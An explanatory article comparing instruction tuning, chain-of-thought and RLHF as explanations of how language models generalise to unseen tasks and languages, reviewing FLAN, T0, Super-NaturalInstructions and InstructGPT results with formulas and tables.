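# Instruction tuning, chain-of-thought and RLHF as explanations of how language models generalise to new tasks and languages

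## The claim and the training stages it compares

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that developers set in two phases. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the network's next-token predictions across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This produces a *base model*. All later training is *post-training*, which turns the base model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. The finished models can do many tasks they weren't specifically trained to do, some of them in languages that barely appear in the post-training data. Researchers disagree about which part of the training makes this possible.

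A widespread claim is that, in models with billions of parameters, generalisation to unseen tasks comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and not from fine-tuning on particular tasks. In RLHF, people compare a model's responses, and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. People who make this claim often also conclude that, if RLHF teaches something as general as following instructions, a model that had its RLHF in English may already serve Norwegian speakers, so nobody needs to pay for post-training in Norwegian.

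People who make the claim usually cite two works from 2022. Chung and colleagues, at Google, studied supervised instruction tuning without RLHF, training models to reproduce example responses for a large collection of tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on example responses and then applied RLHF to produce the InstructGPT models. *Specialist or Generalist?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning for particular language tasks, lists the two works under separate training stages for this reason. Because Chung and colleagues did not use RLHF, their results on unseen tasks cannot show that RLHF is what matters. The work of Ouyang and colleagues is relevant to the claim, but only to what RLHF added to a model that had already been through supervised training.

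Lambert (2025) makes a current and bolder version of the claim in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook whose latest version dates from November 2026. He writes that RLHF "generalizes far better across domains" than instruction tuning. This claim is bolder because an instruction-tuned model is much harder to outperform in unfamiliar domains than a model trained for a single task.

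### Prompting and supervised fine-tuning

In Lambert's example, a base model asked for the capital of France may well continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. It may do this even if it has learned the answer, because one quiz question often follows another in ordinary text.

Users can work around this by writing the prompt so that the right answer becomes the likely continuation. In *few-shot prompting* they put a few solved examples before the new question; in *zero-shot prompting* they give only the question or instruction. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of over 400 papers by Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), stresses that neither method changes the model's parameters. Any success must therefore come from earlier training. Confusingly, researchers who work across languages also use "zero-shot" when they fine-tune a model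 on English examples and then test it in another language, such as Japanese. In that case fine-tuning has changed the parameters, and "zero-shot" means only that it included no Japanese examples.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) does change the parameters. The developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimises the loss

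$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to the $t$-th token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far. A token that already has probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.3. Pretraining uses the same loss. The difference, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter explains, is that the sum here leaves out the prompt, so the model learns to produce answers and not users' questions.

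The formula is the same whether the data cover one task or a thousand. Developers use *task-specific fine-tuning* to train a specialist on one task. In *instruction tuning*, they train a model on many tasks, each phrased as an instruction with a response, in the hope of producing a generalist. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) drew this contrast early and reported that instruction tuning improved a model on tasks outside its tuning data.

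Some evidence supports the low opinion of task-specific tuning. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) mentions experiments, for instance on planning, in which tuning a general model on one task brought no significant improvement, and the conclusion that such tuning merely turns the task into approximate recall. But the usual claim compares RLHF with task-specific fine-tuning and leaves out instruction tuning, which lies between them. If an RLHF model beats a specialist on unfamiliar tasks, the reason could be the reinforcement learning, or it could be that the RLHF model was trained on thousands of different requests and the specialist on a single kind.

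### How RLHF works

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already had SFT. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts with example responses for that first stage. Contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a *reward model*, a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. The last stage used 31,000 prompts without example responses. The SFT model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusted the SFT model's parameters to favour responses with high scores.

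The reward model trains on pairs, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 of them. For each pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $y_c$ is the response that the person chose, $y_r$ the one that the person rejected, and $r$ the reward. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two rewards into a predicted probability that a person prefers $y_c$.

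Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response a reward of 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the person had picked the other response, the loss would have been about 1.31, and training would have changed the rewards much more. Rewards of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, because the prediction depends only on the difference between the rewards, not on their absolute values.

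The reinforcement learning stage then looks for parameters that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model in training has moved from that copy. It is the average, over the model's own responses, of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and it is zero when the two agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people like, and unrestrained optimisation tends to find responses that score well and please nobody. (Ouyang and colleagues also tried a further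 term that rewards the model for still predicting pretraining text well.)

With the penalty, the objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of each response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If the SFT model produces the two responses from the example equally often and $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal RLHF model would produce the better one $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the other. A response with zero probability under the SFT model would stay at zero. In theory, then, RLHF only changes how often the model gives responses that it could already produce after pretraining and SFT. In practice, language models rarely give a response a probability of exactly zero, and if RLHF makes a one-in-a-million response common, someone who sees only the outputs could easily think the model has learned a new skill.

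Lambert argues that RLHF generalises better than SFT because SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one particular response, whereas RLHF compares whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. This is a plausible intuition, not a result, and the part about what to avoid may be wrong. Lambert's chapter on regularisation reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues on how much a model forgets when it learns something new. Negative feedback made no discernible difference in those experiments, but training on the model's own responses did.

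### Verifiable rewards and chain-of-thought

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. If the question is the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs tests. The model produces several complete responses, or *rollouts*, to each question. An algorithm such as GRPO, which compares the rollouts for each question, then makes the successful ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. When all the rollouts for a question fail or all succeed, the comparison provides no training signal, so many developers keep only questions that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. RLVR needs no human preferences, so evidence that it generalises is not evidence that RLHF does, although people often loosely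 call both "RL".

*Chain-of-thought* (CoT) is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In this debate the term can refer to a way of prompting, a kind of training data or a behaviour that reinforcement learning strengthens, and each use implies a different stage as the cause of generalisation.

A model might be asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With CoT prompting, the user shows the model a similar problem with its arithmetic written out, or adds an instruction to think step by step, and the model writes its own steps before it answers 9. No parameters change, so any improvement comes from an ability the model already had. With CoT fine-tuning, developers include written reasoning in the SFT responses, so any improvement is due to SFT. In RLVR, the checker typically checks only the final answer, but training makes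 correct answers more frequent, along with the reasoning that tends to end in them.

Real models combine these stages. According to Lambert, DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples from an earlier model trained by reinforcement learning, then went through large-scale RLVR itself. Attributing R1's abilities to "chain-of-thought" therefore doesn't identify which stage produced them.

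### Four kinds of novelty

"Generalisation" also needs care, because a test can be new to a model in at least four ways. The table illustrates them for a model trained to summarise English-language Reddit posts.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A Reddit post from outside the training set, perhaps longer than any in it |
| Domain | A newspaper article to summarise |
| Task | A request to find the bug in a program |
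| Language | A Norwegian post to summarise in Norwegian |

Hupkes and colleagues describe such differences with two distributions, $p(x)$ for the inputs that occur and $p(y \mid x)$ for the right outputs given an input. New inputs change only $p(x)$, which is called *covariate shift*, and researchers commonly treat a new domain as a larger shift of the same type. A new task changes $p(y \mid x)$. For example, the right label for the same sentence can be "negative" in sentiment classification and "positive" in toxic language detection. Writing the task into the prompt as an instruction eases this problem, because the instruction becomes part of $x$ and a change of task becomes a change of input. A new language can change both distributions at once. Success with one kind of novelty is weak evidence of success with the others, so a model that handles newspaper articles may still fail on Norwegian.

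In nearly all of this literature, an "unseen" task is one absent from post-training. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) defines unseen tasks as instructions that did not occur during training, but researchers can usually check this only for the post-training data, because pretraining corpora are vast and often secret. A tuning set may contain no translation instructions, for example, while the web pages used to train the base model contain millions of translated sentences. Good performance on an unseen task may therefore owe a great deal to pretraining.

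### What an experiment must hold fixed

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that nobody knew which stage was responsible for these models' strong generalisation, or whether the training methods were responsible at all, rather than the models' size or the breadth of their data. To show that one stage is responsible, an experiment has to vary that stage while keeping the base model, the test, the marking method and, as far as possible, the prompts the same.

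Their own design addresses much of this. They compared SFT and RLHF versions of one base model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on inputs similar to the training data and on inputs from elsewhere. They also included a control that uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. In this control, *best-of-N sampling*, the SFT model writes 16 responses and the reward model picks one. If best-of-N did as well as RLHF, the gains would be attributable to the preference data rather than the RL updates.

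RLHF normally starts from an SFT model, so comparing the two measures what RLHF adds to SFT, not what RLHF could do alone. Kirk and colleagues report both the models' scores and the *generalisation gap*, which is the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The gap alone does not show which model is better. A model that falls from 80% to 70% has a larger gap than one that falls from 50% to 45%, but almost anyone would rather use the first because it scores higher on both kinds of input.

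An easier mistake is to change the data along with the method. Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with versions of the same GPT-3 that they had tuned on FLAN and T0, two public collections of tasks written as instructions. This held the base model fixed. But InstructGPT's training prompts and the main test prompts both came largely from users of OpenAI's own service, so any advantage could reflect a better match between training and test data as well as a better method. Prompt format can distort a comparison just as badly. According to Lambert, changing the format can take a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. A base model that fails for this reason may appear to lack an ability that post-training then seems to add.

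Over 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, but Ouyang and colleagues observed that the model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This is suggestive, but it cannot single out RLHF, because the model had also had SFT and its pretraining text was not all English. A cleaner test would start from one base model, change only the language of the post-training, and check whether the answers are right and whether they read like the work of a native speaker. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) studied fluency in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. It compared three post-training approaches on the same pretrained model, and five native speakers each judged 300 pairs of responses.

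## 2021 to early 2022: Fine-tuning on many tasks written as instructions

In 2021 researchers at Google tested whether supervised training on some tasks would make a model better at others. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* describes the resulting model, FLAN. The researchers fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters, on 62 existing datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering. They used no reinforcement learning or human preference data.

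Most of these datasets came as plain inputs and labels. For each dataset, the team wrote ten templates that turned an example into an instruction with a response. A film review with the label "positive" might become a question about whether the reviewer liked the film. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a positive review.

To keep the test tasks out of training, the team sorted the datasets into twelve *task clusters*, such as translation or reading comprehension. Before testing a cluster, they trained a fresh copy of the base model on the other clusters. This was stricter than some earlier work, which counted a dataset as unseen if the model hadn't trained on it, even if the model had trained on others of the same kind.

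One held-out cluster was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Anna flew from Oslo to Rome on Monday" implies that Anna left Oslo on Monday, but not that she was on holiday, and it contradicts the claim that she has never flown. The team removed every inference dataset from training. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar skill. They then gave the model inference questions as instructions, with the possible answers listed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the datasets, without solved examples in the prompt.

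| Dataset | Chance | LaMDA-PT (untuned) | FLAN | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.0 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 63.5 |
| CB | 33.3 | 42.9 | 64.1 | 46.4 |
| ANLI, round 2 | 33.3 | 39.9 | 43.9 | 35.4 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 33.3 | 39.3 | 47.0 | 34.5 |

Across all clusters, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on 20 of 25 datasets. That count uses whichever template scored best on a separate set of labelled examples, which slightly favours FLAN. GPT-3 was also pretrained differently, so the untuned LaMDA-PT is a better comparison for judging the effect of tuning. That comparison is still imperfect, because LaMDA-PT needed prompts in GPT-3's style and FLAN received instructions.

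FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution. Most of these tests were written as unfinished sentences, which the base model had already learned to complete during pretraining, so instructions to complete them added little.

Phrasing the training examples as instructions also mattered. When the team left out the instructions, so that a translation example was just "The dog runs." followed by "Le chien court.", the average score on four held-out task clusters fell from 55.2 to 37.3. That drop exaggerates the effect, because this model was given instructions for the first time during testing. Another model, trained and tested with the task and dataset names in place of instructions, scored 47.0.

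### Whether the method needs a very large model

The Google team repeated the experiment with smaller versions of the base model. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but reduced it at 8 billion, 2 billion and 422 million. The team suggested that learning about 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found otherwise in a concurrent project, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model, T0, had 11 billion parameters. They held out four kinds of task at once: inference, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and telling apart the senses of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets, though it was about a sixteenth the size. They also tuned a version with 3 billion parameters. The scores below are medians over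 differently worded prompts.

| Dataset | Chance | Untuned, 11 billion | T0, 3 billion | T0, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 50.0 | 51.8 | 64.1 | 81.2 |
| CB (inference) | 33.3 | 33.9 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 (inference) | 33.3 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 42.4 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 50.0 | 48.9 | 85.1 | 94.7 |
| WiC (word senses) | 50.0 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 57.2 |

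The small tuned model clearly beat an untuned model nearly four times its size on RTE, CB and StoryCloze, but did no better than guessing on ANLI and WiC. So size still helped, but a model well below 8 billion parameters could benefit from this kind of tuning.

Sanh and colleagues offered two explanations for the disagreement with FLAN. The first is that the base models differed. T0 was built on T5, an encoder-decoder, in which one part of the network reads the whole input and another writes the output. T5 was pretrained mostly to fill in missing stretches of text, then more briefly to predict the next token. FLAN's base model was a decoder, which reads only from left to right, and it was pretrained entirely on next-token prediction.

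The other possible explanation is the prompts. T0's prompts came from 36 contributors, who were free to be inventive. In one, an administrator of a question-and-answer website wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged. The evidence on prompts is mixed. Going from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7 raised T0's median score on 8 of the 11 datasets, but FLAN gained almost nothing from extra templates.

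In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) tested the first explanation directly. They pretrained several kinds of model on the same 168 billion tokens and tuned them all on T0's data. The left-to-right decoder was best before tuning, but an encoder-decoder that had learned to fill in missing text was best afterwards. The encoder-decoder had 11 billion parameters and the decoder 4.8 billion, so this result alone can't separate the effect of the kind of model from the effect of its size.

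In a further experiment, the same group continued pretraining two copies of the left-to-right decoder for another 51 billion tokens. One copy kept predicting the next token, while the other switched to filling in missing text and could read its input in both directions. After identical tuning, the second copy did significantly better on unseen tasks, although both had the same number of parameters and the same amount of pretraining. Letting the first copy read in both directions only during tuning made no meaningful difference. How much a model gains from instruction tuning therefore depends on how it was pretrained as well as on its size.

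Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) assembled a much larger collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions*, containing 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task has a written definition and worked examples. They held out 154 tasks in 12 categories and trained T5 models on the rest, leaving out any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. This left 757 training tasks for the English tests. On the unseen English tasks, an untuned T5 with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches a reference answer. The tuned version, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0.

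T5-large, with about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks. A model with 3 billion parameters scored about the same, 48.4, after training on only 128. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning 40 tasks uses up the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters. Each prompt included two solved examples, which made the tests easier than FLAN's in this respect, but the untuned model received them too. The size threshold in the FLAN experiments seems specific to that base model and training data rather than a general property of instruction tuning.

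Tk-Instruct also outscored InstructGPT by 62.0 to 52.1, with a sixteenth of the parameters. This doesn't show that supervised training is better than RLHF, because Tk-Instruct had trained on prompts in exactly the format of the test. T0 had not, and it scored only 32.3, barely above the untuned T5. Wang, Mishra and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar prompt style lowered T0's score, and it may have lowered InstructGPT's too. Ouyang and colleagues' comparison of InstructGPT with models tuned on FLAN and T0 data has the same weakness, but there the test prompts resembled the ones InstructGPT had trained on.

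The collection included tasks in 55 languages. On 35 unseen non-English tasks, a multilingual version of Tk-Instruct scored 66.1 and InstructGPT scored 52.8. Copying the answer from one of the examples in the prompt would have scored 50.3. The multilingual model had trained on other non-English tasks, so its score is not evidence that tuning on English alone is enough to generalise to other languages.

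### Variety of instructions and number of examples

Results from both large collections suggested that the variety of training tasks matters more than the number of examples. The FLAN team held out three clusters of tasks and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, multiplying the number of training tasks by a given factor brought a roughly constant gain, while using more than 64 examples per task brought almost no gain.

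Real tasks differ in difficulty, length and subject, which makes it hard to tell what the extra tasks contribute. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) removed these differences by using an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for replacing one string of letters with another. Given the rule "iss → art" and the input "mississippi", the right output is "martissippi", because the rule applies only to the first match. The researchers trained small models from scratch on a million examples and tested them on rules not seen in training.

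The training set always contained a million examples, but the number of rules varied, so 200 rules had 5,000 examples each and 1,000 rules had 1,000 each. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply a new one, however many examples of each they had seen. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when each rule appeared only a handful of times. The change was abrupt, at around 400 rules. A likely reason is that a model trained on few rules can learn each one separately, while a model trained on thousands does better to learn how to read a rule and apply it.

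Training on many rules was not enough if the rules were too alike. In another experiment, the researchers trained models only on highly patterned strings, such as "aaabbbccc" (repeated letters) or "abcabc" (repeated groups). Models trained on a single kind of pattern had zero accuracy on less regular strings. Models trained on a mix of repeated letters, repeated groups and mirrored groups could generalise to strings with none of these patterns if there were more than 500 rules. An uneven distribution of examples did little harm with 10,000 rules but hurt models trained on only 1,000, probably because the rarest rules hardly appeared.

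The same researchers also found the effect in pretrained models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement. With too few different instructions, the model succeeded only when there was nothing to replace. In *Only-IF*, a later paper, Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) used algebraic rules such as $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$ with Mistral-7B. They again held the amount of data constant, at 50,000 examples, and the model again did better on unseen rules when it was trained on more rules. Both models are left-to-right decoders with about 7 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the largest model that instruction tuning had harmed in the FLAN experiments.

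Zhang and colleagues' results with ordinary instruction data are less clear-cut. Mistral-7B averaged 39.1 over a set of benchmarks after training on 20,000 examples, mostly of mathematics and programming. Replacing half of these with broader instructions from the OpenOrca collection raised the average to 44.9, while training on 80,000 examples of the original kind raised it only to 41.7. But the mixed data's advantage over the larger dataset came entirely from one benchmark, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Without that benchmark, the model averaged 49.0 with the mixed data and 51.6 with the 80,000 specialised examples. Variety made the model much better at following instructions, but more specialised examples still helped with mathematics and code.

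### Whether the tasks were really unseen

FLAN and T0 both appeared in 2021, before OpenAI published its InstructGPT results in March 2022. Supervised training had already produced models that could do tasks outside their post-training data before anyone published comparable results from RLHF on general instructions. RLHF therefore cannot be necessary for this kind of generalisation, though it may still contribute something.

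The tasks were new to the tuning data, but the pretraining text may have included them. The simplest possibility is that it contained the test questions themselves, so both teams looked for copies. Sanh and colleagues searched T5's pretraining text and found about 5% of the sentences that RTE asks the model to judge, mostly short facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", and 6 in 1,000 for ANLI. When the FLAN team rescored their model without the test questions that overlapped with the pretraining text, its accuracy on RTE went from 84.1% to 84.2%. Copied questions therefore can't account for the gains on inference.

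These searches cannot detect a task that appears in other words. Sanh and colleagues pointed out that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which amount to training data for question answering. They suspected that such material contributes a lot to what models can do without further training. It can't fully explain T0's results, though, because T0 and the untuned T5 had been trained on the same web pages, yet T0 got 81% right on RTE while the untuned model was close to chance. Even if the ability came from pretraining, the model couldn't use it on these prompts until after supervised tuning.

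FLAN's translation scores suggest that tuning mostly made an existing ability easier to use. The untuned model scored 9.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when translating Romanian into English with no examples in the prompt, and 37.5 with five. FLAN, which had no translation in its tuning data, scored 36.8 without examples, nearly as high as the untuned model with five.

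On inference, by contrast, tuning improved accuracy where examples in the prompt did not. On the first round of ANLI, the untuned model got 39.6% right without examples and 39.0% with five, while FLAN got 47.7% without any. These scores don't show whether tuning created a new ability or found a better way to reach an old one. The string-rewriting models avoid this problem because they had no pretraining, so their success with new rules must come from the supervised examples. But every new rule still only replaced letters, which is a much smaller step than going from sentiment analysis to inference.

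## March 2022: What InstructGPT showed about RLHF

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (January 2022), a short announcement of the InstructGPT models, gave early evidence about what RLHF adds to supervised tuning. Ouyang and colleagues published the full experiment in March.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters further, first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then with reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote the example responses, ranked outputs for the reward model and later judged the finished models. All three sizes used the same reward model, which had 6 billion parameters. The training prompts came from two sources.

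| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | What people supplied for each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote most of the SFT prompts because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3. OpenAI trained an early supervised model on such data, let customers try it on its Playground web page, and collected their prompts. About 46% of these prompts asked for writing such as a story or an advertisement, and 11% asked for ideas. Only about 18% involved classification or question answering, which make up much of the training data for FLAN and T0.

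For the reinforcement learning stage, the team kept the usual reward and KL penalty but added a term for ordinary next-token prediction. They call the result PPO-ptx. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

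where $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data.

The team set $\beta$ to 0.02, which makes the KL penalty mild. If training makes a response 1,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is about 0.14 points of reward, since $\log 1000$ is about 6.9. A reward gap of that size between two responses corresponds to a predicted 53% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The team set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every generated response. They also trained versions with $\gamma = 0$, which is plain RLHF. InstructGPT refers to the versions with the pretraining term.

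### How often people preferred each model

The main test used prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. Plain GPT-3 did worst. It did better when the prompt began with a few solved examples, which two members of the team had competed to write. The SFT model did better still, and the RLHF models did best, with or without the pretraining term.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the solved examples 71%. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, though people often quote them as evidence for RLHF. The comparison with the SFT model is better evidence of what RLHF added.

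Ouyang and colleagues also used the SFT model as the baseline for the FLAN and T0 versions of GPT-3, each tuned on about a million examples. The table shows each model's results against that baseline.

| Model (175 billion parameters) | How often contractors preferred it to the SFT model |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 26.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 29.8% |
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |

The SFT model had no reinforcement learning, like the T0 and FLAN versions, yet it beat the T0 version about 73% of the time and the FLAN version about 70%. Its training data had far fewer examples than either public collection, but they were closer to what customers wanted. On this test, better-matched supervised data made about as much difference as adding RLHF did.

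It is tempting to subtract 26.8 from 73.4 and treat the result as a measure of how much better InstructGPT is than the T0 version. Win rates don't combine like that. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from Anthropic, convert them into Elo scores, the ratings that chess players use. If one model leads another by $\Delta$ points, its expected win rate is

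$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

By this formula, InstructGPT leads the SFT model by 176 points, and the SFT model leads the T0 version by 175. These leads add up to 351 points, so InstructGPT should beat the T0 version 88% of the time. In a direct comparison, it won 79% of the time. The same calculation predicts an 87% win rate against FLAN, and the direct result was 78%.

A single score per model therefore doesn't describe these preferences well, perhaps because different models are good at different kinds of request. InstructGPT also won slightly less often against GPT-3 with solved examples (71%) than against the SFT model (73.4%), although the SFT model ranked higher. The margins of error overlap, so this may be chance. Either way, the roughly equal split between better data and RLHF is only an estimate.

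Even the 73.4% does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because InstructGPT also had more human data than the SFT model, which never used the rankings on 33,000 prompts. InstructGPT's data was also more relevant to the test, which consisted of customers' prompts. Customers supplied all of the prompts for reinforcement learning but only a ninth of the SFT prompts. The objection to comparing InstructGPT with FLAN and T0 therefore applies, in a weaker form, to comparing it with its SFT baseline.

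Reinforcement learning also started from a different model than that baseline. The team trained the baseline for 16 passes over the example responses and used the reward model to choose the best version. The starting model for RLHF had only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. These differences probably made the baseline harder to beat, which counts in RLHF's favour, but the comparison is between two complete training procedures rather than one model before and after a single change.

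### New customers with familiar kinds of request

Splitting the data by customer prevented the models from doing well just by remembering one customer's prompts. But the test prompts came through the same service as the training prompts, and unlike the FLAN and T0 teams, the InstructGPT team didn't hold out any type of task. A prompt from a new customer could therefore be a new example of a task the models had already trained on, such as writing a poem.

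InstructGPT also did well on prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, which were less often phrased as instructions. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. When the team trained reward models on four groups of contractors and tested them on a fifth, the models predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups used in training. This is good evidence that the models had not just learned the tastes of a few individuals, though the contractors who had produced no training data came from the same suppliers as the others.

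A better test of unfamiliar input is TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Given a prompt with six sample questions and answers, the largest GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 25% of the time, according to an automatic marker. The SFT model scored 27%, plain RLHF 75% and InstructGPT 69%. Almost all the gain appeared after SFT, so RLHF itself seems to have helped outside customers' requests.

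The size of the gain is doubtful, however. Two of TruthfulQA's creators told the team that the automatic scoring exaggerated it. Human judges still found an improvement, which the paper describes as small but significant. When the team added an instruction to avoid common myths and decline to answer if unsure, InstructGPT's automatic score fell to 32%, compared with 24% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had become more likely to give a safe but uninformative answer.

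Results on RTE, one of the inference tests from the FLAN and T0 experiments, are similarly mixed. The table shows accuracy for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | Plain RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solved examples | 56.3% | 57.0% | 70.4% | 66.8% |
| 15 solved examples | 61.4% | 70.0% | 71.1% | 76.5% |

The improvement came with RLHF when the prompt contained no solved examples, but SFT alone achieved most of plain RLHF's improvement when examples were included. RLHF may therefore have made the model better at understanding what it was being asked to do, rather than at inference. The test has only 277 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

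InstructGPT also failed on some simple requests in English. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories, including that the sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues attributed such answers to a shortage of training prompts with false premises. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. The team suspected that the model hedged this way because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. If so, the model had generalised a preference learned through RLHF to a question where hedging made the answer worse.

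### French, Swedish and code

There is much less evidence on other languages than on customers' requests. Ouyang and colleagues thought English might make up 99% or more of their data, rather than the 96% estimated by a language classifier. Post-training therefore included small amounts of at least 20 other languages, among them French, Swedish and Norwegian.

In the best-known example, the prompt was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more ideas for stories, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Given the same request in Swedish, it wrote a story in English and left the Swedish word for frog, "groda", in two of its sentences.

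The team chose these prompts to illustrate particular behaviours but did not select among the outputs. They reported that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language, but did not measure how often. Whether the Swedish story counts as a success depends on what the user needs. The model understood the request, which is a kind of cross-lingual transfer, but a Swedish publisher couldn't have used the result.

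The evidence on code is similar. One prompt contains a short Python function that calculates binomial coefficients, followed by a question about the purpose of the list `C`. GPT-3 responded with a set of multiple-choice answers, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right. The example exaggerates the contrast, though, because GPT-3 answered this question in about half of its attempts.

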